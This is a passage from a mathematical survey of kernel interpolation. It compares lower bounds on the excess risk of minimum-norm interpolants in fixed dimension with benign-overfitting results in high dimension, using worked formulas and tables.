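For small z, sinh(z) is close to z. When γ is much larger than the gap, the weights therefore approach (x_2 − x)/Δ and (x − x_1)/Δ, and the fit approaches the straight line between the labels. Belkin and colleagues obtained the same limit in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* by letting 1/γ go to zero. In Rakhlin and Zhai's notation, this is the limit of small c, since large c means a narrow kernel, but their introduction mistakenly attaches it to large c. When γ is much smaller than the gap, both weights are nearly zero in the middle of the gap, so the fit falls to nearly zero there.

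So on a line, a prediction cannot average over many labels. It uses only two, and a wider kernel changes their weights without bringing in a third.

For large n, f is nearly constant across a gap, and the error at x is

f̂(x) − f(x) = (a·ε_1 + b·ε_2) − (1 − a − b)·f(x).

The first bracket is noise that the fit passes on, and the second term is signal that it loses. With evenly spaced inputs and τ = Δ/γ, averaging the squares over the gap gives an excess risk of

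σ²·[coth(τ)/τ − 1/sinh²(τ)] + f²·[3/2 − (3/τ)·tanh(τ/2) − tanh²(τ/2)/2].

| Bandwidth γ, in multiples of the gap | Noise passed on (multiple of σ²) | Signal lost (multiple of f²) | Excess risk if f² = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67σ² |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60σ² |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50σ² |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62σ² |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90σ² |

The widest kernel has an excess risk of 2σ²/3, the same as linear interpolation. Narrowing the kernel filters out both noise and signal, and when the two are equally strong, even the best width leaves an excess risk of about half the noise variance. The values in the table do not depend on the sample size n.

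For random inputs with noise of plus or minus 1, we also compare gaps where both neighbours have noise +1 with gaps of the same length where both have −1. With s = a + b, the errors are s − (1 − s)f and −s − (1 − s)f. The average of their squares is s² + (1 − s)²f², which is at least f²/(1 + f²) for every s. Each kind makes up about a quarter of all gaps, so for large n the excess risk is at least about half the average of f²/(1 + f²), for all bandwidths at once. If f² = 1, this bound is a quarter of the noise variance.

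This calculation matters because Rakhlin and Zhai's proof, as written, does not cover d = 1, although the theorem's wording includes it because 1 is odd. The upper bound on the norm requires the average of 1/r_i to be of order n^(1/d), where r_i is the distance from x_i to its nearest neighbour. Their bound on the expected value of 1/r_i contains the factor d/(d − 1), and the one for 1/r_i² contains d/(d − 2). At d = 1 the first factor is infinite and the second is negative.

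A sharper estimate would not fix this, because on a line a few pairs of random points lie so close together that the expected value of 1/r_i is infinite, and the average over a sample is typically of order n·log n instead of n. The written proof therefore begins at d = 3. Two later proofs also exclude the line. Buchholz's proof and the one in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026), which also counts the volume of spoiled balls, both require a Sobolev order below 3d/4. The Laplace kernel has order (d+1)/2, so it meets this condition only when d > 2. The direct calculation shows that the conclusion still holds at d = 1.

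### From the theorem to the title

Rakhlin and Zhai's title calls the consistency of interpolation with Laplace kernels a high-dimensional phenomenon. Part of this claim follows from the theorem, which implies that the excess risk of Laplace interpolation cannot go to zero as n grows if d stays fixed.

The theorem does not show that the error falls when d rises. The proof does not specify how the constant C depends on d, apart from the factor β^d, which comes from the volume of the balls. Even with β held at one quarter, the balls that fill 6.5% of the space at d = 3 fill less than 0.0001% at d = 11. This decrease makes the lower bound smaller, but the error can still be large when the lower bound is small, so the decrease does not explain why high dimension helps.

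For the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, for example, counting only the excess risk inside such balls would give a lower bound that shrinks with d in the same way, but the rule's total excess risk tends to σ² in every dimension.

The positive half of the title's claim needs an upper bound on the error, and for this Rakhlin and Zhai relied on earlier work by Liang and Rakhlin. The Laplace kernel has a kink, so it does not meet that work's assumptions. Rakhlin and Zhai remark in their introduction that a weaker smoothness condition is enough, so the guarantee extends to the Laplace kernel when d is about as large as n, but they did not write out a proof. They also state that the error does not converge to zero "unless d scales with n", but their theorem rules out convergence only for constant d and does not establish how fast d must grow.

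The abstract presents the result as support for the empirical pattern that kernel interpolation does well on some high-dimensional data sets and badly on low-dimensional ones. The support is weaker than it sounds, because every data set has a fixed dimension. With Buchholz's extension to even d, the theorem applies to MNIST images, which have d = 784, just as it does to data with d = 3. In both cases, some error remains however large n becomes. The empirical pattern depends on how large that error is at each d and how much data it takes to reach the limit, but the proof does not estimate either quantity.

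The title of Rakhlin and Zhai's paper specifies Laplace kernels, a restriction that later summaries sometimes drop. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) describes the theorem as "making consistency a high-dimensional phenomenon", then reports in the next sentence that kernels with a sharp spike added can interpolate consistently in fixed dimension. The two statements are compatible only if the first is about the Laplace kernel and others like it. Rakhlin and Zhai ruled out consistency in fixed dimension for fits whose spikes and signal share one bandwidth.

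## Inconsistency for other kernels and for near-interpolating fits

Rakhlin and Zhai's theorem applies to exact interpolation with the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions. Later theorems relax all three restrictions, but each lacks some feature of the original, such as random inputs, a tunable bandwidth or a constant lower bound, and no single result contains all the others.

### Sobolev kernels on random inputs

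Buchholz stayed closest to the original setting. The assumptions on the inputs and on f are much the same, except that the bounded region need not be a ball, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The kernel may be any Matérn kernel whose Sobolev order s satisfies

d/2 < s < 3d/4.

With probability 1 − O(1/n), the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolant is then at least a positive constant simultaneously for all bandwidths γ < 1. The result holds in both even and odd dimensions.

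Since s = α + d/2, the upper limit on s means that the Matérn parameter α must be below d/4. The Laplace kernel qualifies when d ≥ 3, and the smoother Matérn kernels with α = 3/2 and α = 5/2 qualify only when d ≥ 7 and d ≥ 11, respectively. This restriction is odd for a theorem about low dimensions, and it comes from the method of proof.

Rakhlin and Zhai bounded the interpolant's norm by building another interpolating function out of bumps. Buchholz instead starts from the formula yᵀK^(-1)y for the squared norm. For pure noise, its average is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of K's eigenvalues, so Buchholz has to show that few eigenvalues are very small. Small eigenvalues appear when data points nearly coincide, because the corresponding rows of K are nearly equal.

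Robert Schaback made this precise in 1995. If all points are at least r apart and r is smaller than γ, every eigenvalue of K is at least a constant times (r/γ)^(2s−d). The proof replaces k with a kernel whose Fourier transform is smaller at every frequency, which can only lower the smallest eigenvalue. If the replacement also vanishes beyond distance r, its matrix is diagonal and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries.

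Random data contain a few pairs much closer together than the spacing n^(-1/d). There are about n²/2 pairs, and each is closer than r with a probability of order r^d, so the smallest distance is of order n^(-2/d). Schaback's bound is therefore very weak for the full data set. Buchholz shows that after removing a suitable fraction κ of the points, the rest are at least (κ/n)^(1/d) apart, up to a constant. At least (1 − κ)n eigenvalues of the full matrix are no smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of the reduced one. Varying κ from one half down to about (log n)/n therefore bounds nearly the whole spectrum.

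The resulting norm is of the same order as for evenly spaced points. A Sobolev inequality then completes the argument for wide kernels, because it implies that a function that equals 1 at some point cannot have both a small Sobolev norm and a small mean square. To cover bandwidths tuned to the noisy labels, Buchholz proves the norm bound for γ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The norm of a function never decreases when γ increases, so the bound extends to the values in between.

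### Where the argument breaks

The limit on s comes from pairs of points that lie close together. In the bump construction, a point whose nearest neighbour is at distance r adds about r^(-(2s−d)) to the squared norm when γ = 1. The probability that r is below a small value t is proportional to t^d, so the average of r^(-(2s−d)) is finite only if 2s − d < d, or s < d.

The table gives orders of magnitude for a million random points in two dimensions. The typical spacing is 0.001, and the closest pair is about 0.000001 apart.

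| Sobolev order s | Norm contribution of the closest pair | Total for a million points at typical spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10^3 | 3 × 10^7 |
| 1.5 | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| 2 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| 3 | 10^24 | 10^18 |

At s = 3, the closest pair contributes a million times as much as all the typical points together. An upper bound of 10^24 can't show that the fit is smooth around a typical point, because, divided among a million points, it would allow each a spike about 30 times narrower than the spacing. Such narrow spikes would do very little harm, though the real interpolant may not have them. Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels are inconsistent too.

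The Laplace kernel on a line has s = d = 1, exactly at the limit, which is why the average of 1/r_i diverged in Rakhlin and Zhai's proof.

When s is between 3d/4 and d, typical points still dominate the average norm, but its random fluctuations are harder to control. They depend on the sum of the squared reciprocals of the eigenvalues, and the smallest eigenvalues start to dominate that sum at s = 3d/4. Buchholz thinks the theorem could probably be extended to s < d.

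### Exact errors on a regular grid

A regular grid has no close pairs, so very smooth kernels cause no such difficulty. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, placed N points at equal intervals on a circle, and N^d points on the corresponding grid in d dimensions. Each coordinate is an angle, so the space is a torus and has no boundary. Their kernels depend only on the difference between two inputs. Examples are periodic versions of the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel and the Cauchy kernel, the last of which is 1/(1 + (x − x′)²/γ²) in one dimension. They write the bandwidth as M = 1/γ, so a large bandwidth in their paper means a narrow kernel.

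On a grid of N points, waves with frequencies i, i + N, i + 2N and so on take identical values at every data point. The labels contain no information about which of these frequencies is present. The interpolant divides each component of the labels among the frequencies in its group, in proportion to the kernel's Fourier coefficients G. Adding up the squares gives the error due to noise:

(σ²/N) Σ_i [Σ_m G(i + mN)² / (Σ_m G(i + mN))²].

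The outer sum runs over the N groups, and the inner sums run over the frequencies in each group. If K frequencies in a group have equal coefficients and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/K, so a flat spectrum reduces the effect of the noise.

It also dilutes the signal. The approximation error is the squared distance from f to the nearest weighted sum of the n kernel bumps, whatever the weights. For a component of f at a low frequency i, the share of its energy that no such sum can reproduce is

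1 − G(i)² / Σ_m G(i + mN)².

With K equal coefficients, this is 1 − 1/K. To spread noise over many frequencies, the spectrum must stay flat well beyond frequency N, which makes the kernel narrower than the spacing. But then the kernel bumps barely overlap, and no combination of them can follow a smooth function.

The next table evaluates these formulas for the Gaussian kernel on a fine one-dimensional grid with a slowly varying f. The last column also includes a smaller third part, which arises because interpolation doesn't choose the best weights even when the labels are clean. (The published formula for that part has a superfluous factor 1/N, but the theorems do not depend on it.)

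| Bandwidth γ, in multiples of the spacing | Noise error (multiple of σ²) | Approximation error (multiple of f²) | Excess risk if f² = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00σ² |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90σ² |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.63σ² |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.79σ² |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.95σ² |

A wide Gaussian kernel passes on essentially all of the noise variance, as the 1-nearest-neighbour rule does, whereas a wide Laplace kernel passes on two thirds. At the best width, the Gaussian kernel's excess risk is still about 0.63σ², compared with about half of σ² for the Laplace kernel on the same grid. More data does not reduce any of these values.

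Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the error stays above a positive constant for every non-zero f with enough square-integrable derivatives (one in one dimension, and d/2 + 1 in general). The result requires the kernel's Fourier coefficients to decrease steadily and fast enough. All three example kernels satisfy this condition, but it excludes kernels with a long, low spectral tail, including the spiky kernels that interpolate consistently in fixed dimension.

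They state the result for any bandwidth, "even if chosen adaptively", which goes slightly beyond their proof. The proof averages the error over the noise with the bandwidth held fixed, so it covers bandwidths that depend on n and on the grid but not, strictly, those chosen by looking at the noisy labels. Buchholz's theorem does cover those.

Unlike the other proofs, the exact formulas also show how the noise error depends on dimension. The Gaussian kernel is a product over coordinates, so in d dimensions the noise error, in units of σ², is the d-th power of its one-dimensional value. At a bandwidth equal to the spacing, it falls from 0.90σ² on a line to 0.34σ² in ten dimensions, while the approximation error for a slowly varying f remains negligible. The limit is positive for each fixed d, but it can be much smaller when d is large. With a very wide kernel, increasing the dimension barely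 reduces the noise error, because the one-dimensional value is close to 1 and so is any moderate power of it.

### "Generalizes poorly" as a statement about rates

For random inputs, Li, Zhang and Lin, in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, removed the upper limit on smoothness but reached a weaker conclusion. They use the same kernel, with the same bandwidth, for all sample sizes. Their main assumption is that the kernel's eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …, which for large n are close to the leading eigenvalues of K/n, decrease like i^(-β) for some β > 1. For a Sobolev space of order s, β is 2s/d, so every s > d/2 is allowed. They also assume a regularity condition on the eigenfunctions, a mild continuity condition on the kernel, and noise with variance at least σ² everywhere.

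The theorem states that for every ε > 0, once n is large enough, the excess risk averaged over the noise is at least

c · σ² · n^(-ε)

with high probability over the inputs, where c is a positive constant. This rules out every power-law rate of improvement, even one as slow as n^(-0.01). It doesn't prove inconsistency, because the sample size at which the bound takes effect depends on ε. An excess risk of 1/log n, for example, would satisfy the theorem and still go to zero. It would be 0.14 at a thousand points and 0.07 at a million, and each further halving would require squaring n.

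Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty does far better. If s = 2, d = 3 and f belongs to the same Sobolev space, its excess risk falls like n^(-4/7), so a thousandfold increase in data reduces it by a factor of about fifty. "Poorly" here means that interpolation does not achieve this kind of reduction, whether or not its error eventually vanishes.

The proof shows why the bound is slightly weaker than a constant. Let V(λ) be the part of the error that comes from noise when the ridge penalty is λ. A larger penalty always reduces V, so V(0) is at least V(λ) for every λ. For penalties that are not too small, V(λ) is of order σ²λ^(-1/β)/n, where λ^(-1/β) is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ, and so the number of directions in which the fit follows the noise. At λ = n^(-β) this number would be n, and V would be of order σ². Li and colleagues could justify the approximation only for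 penalties larger than n^(-β) by a factor of some small power of n, which is why the bound contains the factor n^(-ε).

They say their examples include all the kernels that Beaglehole and colleagues treated, but this is wrong for the Gaussian and Cauchy kernels, whose eigenvalues fall exponentially on the circle and so violate the power-law assumption.

### Fits that stop short of interpolation

In practice, training usually ends before the error on the training labels is exactly zero, and many methods include a small ridge penalty. Haas and colleagues showed that neither prevents inconsistency if the fit has still absorbed a fixed share of the noise. Their Theorem 1 uses Buchholz's assumptions on the data and the same range of s. It applies to every function g in the RKHS that meets two conditions:

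- **Overfitting.** The mean squared training error of g is at most (1 − a)σ², for some fixed a > 0.
- **Moderate norm.** The RKHS norm of g is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum-norm interpolant's.

For large n, with probability 1 − O(1/n), all such functions have an excess risk of at least cσ². The constant c > 0 depends on a and on the multiple allowed for the norm, but not on n.

The threshold σ² is natural because the true regression function f has a training error of about σ². A fit with a smaller training error has moved from f towards the noisy labels. To extend the volume argument, Haas and colleagues had to show that such a fit differs from f at no less than a fixed share of the data points. This holds because a few points cannot account for much of the total noise. In a large Gaussian sample, the 1% of points with the largest noise contribute about 8% of the sum of squares,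 so a function that equals f at the other 99% has a training error of at least about 0.92σ². Any fit with a training error of 0.9σ² must therefore differ from f at more than 1% of the points, and the norm condition then makes it wrong in a neighbourhood of many of them.

Their Proposition 2 shows that the norm condition holds automatically for the usual training methods, namely gradient flow started from zero and run for any length of time, with any ridge penalty or none. The interpolant fully reproduces the labels' component along each eigenvector of K, while the trained function reproduces a fraction of it between 0 and 1. The squared norm is the sum of the squared reproduced components, each divided by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the trained function's norm never exceeds the interpolant's.

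For these methods, the training error determines whether the theorem applies. Early stopping or a ridge penalty cannot make the fit consistent if the training error stays below σ² by a fixed proportion as n grows. Both of the theorem's conditions, overfitting and a moderate norm, are necessary. Well-tuned ridge regression has a moderate norm and is consistent, but it does not overfit in this sense. Spiky kernels produce consistent interpolants, but their norms, measured in a fixed Sobolev space, are much larger than the minimum.

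### Any smoothness on the sphere

Theorem 6 of Haas and colleagues removes the upper limit on s for inputs on a sphere and replaces the factor n^(-ε) with a constant. The kernel must be a fixed function of the inner product of the two inputs, and its RKHS must be a Sobolev space of order s > d/2, where d is now the dimension of the surface. The noise may vary in size and distribution from place to place, provided its variance is at least σ². The expected excess risk then stays above cσ² if

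- the ridge penalty is at most of order n^(-2s/d), and
- the training time is at least of order n^(2s/d).

The surface of an ordinary globe has dimension d = 2. With s = 2 and n = 1,000, these thresholds are about 10^(-6) for the penalty and 10^6 for the training time, up to constants.

They follow from a lower bound that adds up the noise in n directions, one for each eigenvalue of K/n. With full training and penalty λ, the direction with eigenvalue λ_i contributes roughly

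(σ²/n) · (λ_i/(λ_i + λ))².

When λ is far below λ_i, the last factor is close to 1 and the fit follows the noise in that direction. Most of the n eigenvalues are of order n^(-2s/d), so a penalty of that order or smaller leaves a fixed share of the noise in the fit, while a much larger one removes nearly all of it. Haas and colleagues note that larger penalties give consistency for comparable kernels on ordinary regions, so the threshold appears sharp. This threshold is the same n^(-β) that Li and colleagues' result could approach but not reach.

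The conclusion is about the expected excess risk, which is weaker than a statement about most data sets. An expectation can stay positive because of very large errors on a few samples, while the error on typical samples goes to zero. Haas and colleagues believe they could strengthen the result for Gaussian noise. They restrict the result to the sphere because the proof compares K with the matrix of a second kernel, obtained by averaging the product k(x, z)k(z, x′) over inputs z. The second kernel's RKHS is again a Sobolev space on the sphere, but need not be on an open region.

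### Other norms and other losses

Every result so far relies on a kernel and squared error. Karhadkar and colleagues drop both. They measure smoothness by the integral of the p-th power of each derivative up to a whole-number order s, for any p ≥ 1. Only p = 2 gives a Hilbert space, where kernel formulas are available. For other p, the minimum-norm interpolant does not depend linearly on the labels, so there is no matrix K with eigenvalues to bound.

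The loss can be any continuous function that is zero only when the prediction equals the label, provided it does not grow too fast. Absolute error raised to any power of at least one qualifies. The noise condition requires only that, at every input, a label used as a prediction has at least some fixed probability of doing worse than the best prediction by a fixed amount.

The theorem holds for d/p < s < 1.5d/p, which for p = 2 is Buchholz's range. It covers every interpolant whose norm is at most A times the minimum, where A ≥ 1. (Karhadkar and colleagues call this factor γ, but it has nothing to do with a bandwidth.) For large n, with high probability, the excess risk of all such interpolants is at least

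C · A^(-pd/(sp−d)).

The exponent comes from the size of the ball that each noisy label spoils. A larger norm allows steeper spikes, so the guaranteed radius of each ball shrinks to A^(-p/(sp−d)) times the spacing. Raising this factor to the power d gives the total volume of the n balls.

For p = 2, the lower bound is C · A^(-2d/(2s−d)). The Laplace kernel has Sobolev order s = (d+1)/2, so 2s − d = 1 and the exponent is −2d. Doubling the permitted norm therefore divides the bound by 2^6 = 64 in three dimensions and by about four million in eleven.

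A simple construction shows that the lower bound must have this weakness. Suppose we add to the true function f a spike of width w at each data point, tall enough to reach the label. If w is a small fraction of the spacing between points, the ratio A of this function's norm to the minimum is of order (spacing/w)^((2s−d)/2). The spikes occupy a share of the space of order (w/spacing)^d, which is A^(-2d/(2s−d)), the same power as in the lower bound. So some interpolants with a norm only moderately above the minimum suffer far less error from the noise, especially when d is large, but minimising a standard Sobolev norm does not select them.

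### Coverage and open cases

None of these theorems covers the Gaussian kernel with random inputs. Beaglehole and colleagues assume that the inputs lie on a grid, and the other results assume Sobolev smoothness or power-law eigenvalues. Buchholz expects kernels this smooth to require entirely different techniques, because the interpolant's norm grows exponentially rather than as a power of n.

For Matérn kernels with s ≥ 3d/4 on an ordinary region, the only general result for random inputs is by Li and colleagues. It assumes a fixed bandwidth and does not rule out very slow convergence.

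Neither Buchholz's theorem nor Rakhlin and Zhai's covers the Laplace kernel in two dimensions. Its order is s = 3/2, exactly 3d/4, while Buchholz's theorem requires s < 3d/4. Rakhlin and Zhai's theorem requires odd d. The grid result does include this case, and Li and colleagues rule out power-law rates for it at a fixed bandwidth. A constant lower bound for random inputs is still missing, especially with a tuned bandwidth. Extending Buchholz's theorem to s < d would supply it.

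These are gaps in the proofs, and none of the results suggests that a standard kernel becomes consistent there. In the table, "constant" means a positive lower bound, independent of n, on the excess risk.

| Result | Inputs | Kernels or norms | Fits covered | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and Zhai | Random, in a ball, d odd (written proof from d = 3) | Laplace, all bandwidths | Minimum-norm interpolant | Constant, with high probability |
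| Buchholz | Random, in a bounded region | Matérn with d/2 < s < 3d/4, all γ < 1 | Minimum-norm interpolant | Constant, with high probability |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | Regular grid on a torus | Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and similar, bandwidth chosen without the noisy labels | Minimum-norm interpolant | Constant, averaged over the noise |
| Li and colleagues | Random | Fixed kernel with power-law eigenvalues, including any s > d/2 | Minimum-norm interpolant | cσ²n^(-ε) for every ε > 0, with high probability over inputs |
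| Haas and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Random, in a bounded region | Sobolev kernels with d/2 < s < 3d/4 | Training error below σ² by a fixed share, norm within a fixed factor of the minimum | Constant times σ², with high probability |
| Haas and colleagues, Theorem 6 | Random, on a sphere | Fixed inner-product kernels with any s > d/2 | Interpolation, late stopping, weak ridge penalties | Constant times σ², in expectation |
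| Karhadkar and colleagues | Random, in a bounded region | Sobolev norms with d/p < s < 1.5d/p | Interpolants with norm within a factor A of the minimum | Constant times A^(-pd/(sp−d)), with high probability |

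## How kernel interpolation improves as dimension grows

Every lower bound so far assumes that d stays fixed as n grows. If d grows too, minimum-norm interpolation can be consistent. The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, where the kernel is the inner product of two inputs.

### Noise hidden in many small directions

Suppose each of n inputs has D > n features, and the labels are y_i = x_i·θ + ε_i for an unknown coefficient vector θ. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then fit the labels exactly. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the excess risk of the vector with the smallest Euclidean norm tends to zero.

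A small example contains the main idea. One feature has variance 1 and carries all the signal, with coefficient θ. The other N features have a small variance v and are independent of the signal feature, of each other and of the labels. The matrix K of inner products between training inputs is then a sum of two parts, one from the signal feature and one from the small features. In the part from the small features, each diagonal entry is a sum of N squares, about Nv, while each off-diagonal entry is a sum of N products with random signs, about √N·v. If N is much larger than n, the diagonal dominates and

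K ≈ K_signal + Nv·I.

Ridge regression on the signal feature alone would use K_signal + nλI, so the small features act as an implicit ridge penalty. This penalty shrinks the estimated signal coefficient to about n/(n + Nv) of its unpenalized value, which adds roughly (Nv/(n + Nv))²θ² to the excess risk.

Because the fit is exact, the model also fits the noise, and it does so almost entirely through the N small coefficients. At a training input, these coefficients align with the input's own small features, and their contributions add up to ε_i. At a new input, the small features are unrelated to the coefficients, so the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a variance of about σ²n/N. The table shows three cases with n = 100.

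| Small features N | Variance v | Hidden penalty Nv | Excess risk from noise | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.018σ² | 0.008θ² |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.010σ² | 0.83θ² |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.0σ² | 0.005θ² |

In the middle row, the small features are too strong, and the hidden penalty wipes out most of the signal. In the last row, there are too few of them to spread the noise over. (The approximation for K is poor when N is only twice n, so that row uses the risk formula given further below.)

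For a general covariance matrix with eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …, Bartlett and colleagues replace N with two effective ranks:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

Both equal the number of directions after the k-th if those directions all have the same variance, and both are smaller if the variances are unequal. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, noise then adds

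σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the excess risk. The term k*/n is the usual price of estimating k* coefficients from n data points, and n/R_{k*} comes from the noise stored in the remaining directions. In the first row of the table, k* = 1 and R_1 = 10,000, so the two terms add up to 0.02σ².

The fit is consistent if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r_0/n all tend to zero. The condition on r_0, which is necessary up to a logarithmic factor, keeps the fit from losing the signal. Features that all have variance 1 violate it. For Gaussian features of this kind, *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* shows that noise adds exactly σ²n/(D − n − 1) to the error and that the fit loses a share (D − n)/D of the signal. With n = 100 and D = 10,000, noise adds only 1% of its variance to the error, but the predictor is nearly useless because it loses 99% of the signal.

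The conditions are hard to meet when the covariance stays the same as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues considered infinitely many features with eigenvalues i^(-α)·(log(i + 1))^(-β), and found that the conditions hold only for α = 1 and β > 1, where the sum of the eigenvalues barely converges. A Matérn kernel in fixed dimension also amounts to linear regression on infinitely many features, the eigenfunctions of the kernel, but its eigenvalues fall like i^(-2s/d) with 2s/d > 1, which is too fast. This is only an analogy, because eigenfunctions are not independent features. The conditions are much easier to meet if the covariance can change with n. The leading eigenvalues can then fall exponentially, provided the data also have a small, equal variance in each of far more than n other directions, and the sum of these small variances is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

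### Other norms and distributions

Training algorithms other than gradient descent can favour norms other than the Euclidean one. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gave conditions for consistency under a general norm when the features are Gaussian. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) removed the Gaussian assumption for linear regression with independent features whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones.

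They treat the norms (Σ|w_i|^p)^(1/p) with p > 1 in detail. For a fixed number of signal features and N small features of variance v, the fit is consistent, ignoring logarithms, if

v·N^(2/q) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/q, 1), where q = p/(p − 1).

For p = 2, this reduces to Nv ≪ n ≪ N, as in the example above. Smaller values of p require many more small features. With n = 100, N must be much larger than 100 for p = 2, 1,000 for p = 1.5, and 10^11 for p = 1.1.

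At p = 1, whether the fit is consistent depends on the distribution of the features, not just their covariance. Gaussian features with a suitable covariance give a consistent fit. Barzilai and Shamir kept the covariance the same but used features that take only the values +√v and −√v. For a suitable noise distribution and a number of features exponential in n, the excess risk is then at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. With so many two-valued features, every pattern of n signs occurs in some feature. Minimising the norm then amounts to minimising the largest residual on the signal feature, so a few extreme noise values determine the fit. With Gaussian features, it amounts to minimising the average squared residual. When the norm is not Euclidean, the fit can therefore be consistent for one data set and inconsistent for another with identical effective ranks.

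### The hidden ridge penalty of a curved kernel

Kernels with curvature produce a similar penalty even without extra features. Liang and Rakhlin studied kernels of the form k(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d), where h is a smooth curved function and d is comparable to n.

Suppose the input coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x·x/d is close to 1 for every input, and x·x′/d is close to 0 for two different inputs, with fluctuations of order 1/√d. At d = 1,000, x·x′/d is typically within about 0.03 of 0. The squared distance between two inputs, divided by d, is about 2 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so all the points are nearly equidistant.

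For two different inputs, the straight line h(0) + h′(0)t is therefore a good approximation to h. It is a bad one on the diagonal of K, where t is about 1. Take h(t) = e^t. The off-diagonal entries are about 1, give or take 0.03, and the line describes them well. The diagonal entries are about 2.72, whereas the line gives 2. The difference of 0.72 appears on the diagonal only, so

K ≈ h(0)·J + h′(0)·XXᵀ/d + ρI, with ρ = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0),

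where J is the matrix of ones and the rows of X are the training inputs. Noureddine El Karoui had proved in 2010 that the approximation error, measured by the largest amount by which it can stretch a unit vector, tends to zero. If the average variance of the coordinates is u instead of 1, then ρ = h(u) − h(0) − h′(0)u. A linear h has no curvature, and ρ is zero.

Away from the training data, the interpolant is thus close to a ridge regression that is linear in the inputs, with ρ in place of nλ. It can still match every label because each training input is more similar to itself than the linear part accounts for. The kernel in the first section, which has an added term for identical inputs, matches the labels with spikes of zero width. The kernel here is continuous, so its spikes have some width, but in high dimension a new input almost never lands near a training input. The argument depends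 on the kernel only at distance zero and near the typical distance, so a kink at zero, like that of the Laplace kernel, should not matter.

The hidden penalty does not guarantee a good fit. Liang and Rakhlin make these assumptions:

- The ratio d/n stays between two positive constants.
- After a linear rescaling, the coordinates are independent and have slightly more than eight finite moments.
- The noise variance is bounded, and f has a moderate norm in the RKHS.

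Under these conditions, the bound on excess risk has two terms, one for noise and one for lost signal. Both are small only if most of the data's variance lies in relatively few directions. If a share e of the directions has variance 1 and the rest have none, the noise term is of order σ²e·d/n and the signal term is of order e, so both vanish as e goes to zero. When all directions have equal variance, as with spherical Gaussian data, the noise error itself, not just its bound, stays large.

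Liang and Rakhlin also computed the bounds, up to constants, for d = 100, n = 500 and several covariance matrices. With quickly decaying variances, the hidden penalty was 0.005, the noise term 14.3 and the signal term 0.08. With slowly decaying variances, the penalty was 0.75, the noise term 0.19 and the signal term 1.6. The kernel and the data determine the penalty, so the user cannot adjust it without changing the kernel.

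The hidden penalty can be enough on real data. Liang and Rakhlin found that for all 45 pairs of MNIST digits (d = 784, about 10,000 images per pair), a Gaussian kernel had a lower test error with no explicit penalty than with λ = 0.1 or λ = 1. But they did not add label noise, and MNIST has very little, so this experiment provides little evidence about the harm from fitting noise.

### Blocks of equal eigenvalues

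To find out how fast d must grow, it helps to put the data on a sphere in d dimensions and use a rotation-invariant kernel, one that depends only on the angle between two inputs. The Gaussian kernel on the sphere is an example. The eigenfunctions of such a kernel are polynomials called spherical harmonics, and all those of the same degree share one eigenvalue. The number of directions in such a block depends strongly on d:

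| Degree | Directions, d = 3 | Directions, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 5,049 |
| 3 | 7 | 171,600 |
| 4 | 9 | 4,416,225 |

The effective-rank conditions require large blocks of equal eigenvalues. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, the data suffice to estimate the 101 coefficients up to degree 1, and the 5,049 degree-2 directions, which have equal eigenvalues, can absorb the noise. In three dimensions, no block is ever large compared with n.

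Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, used a formula that makes this precise. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the kernel and β_i the coefficients of f along the eigenfunctions. Choose κ so that the shares L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) add up to n. The predicted risk is

[σ² + Σ(1 − L_i)²β_i²] · n/(n − Σ L_i²).

The share L_i is the fraction of component i that the fit reproduces, and κ acts as a hidden ridge penalty. If the shares are small and spread over many components, such as 100n components with L_i = 0.01 each, then Σ L_i² is 0.01n and noise raises the risk by only 1%. If nearly n components have L_i close to 1, the denominator approaches zero and the risk becomes very large.

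The formula assumes that the eigenfunctions can be replaced by Gaussian variables without changing the expected risk, so it is not a theorem about real kernels. It agrees well with simulations and experiments on real data for the Gaussian kernel, but Medvedev and colleagues note that it might fail for the neural tangent kernel in fixed dimension. All their results concern the predicted risk.

### Fixed, logarithmic and sub-polynomial dimension

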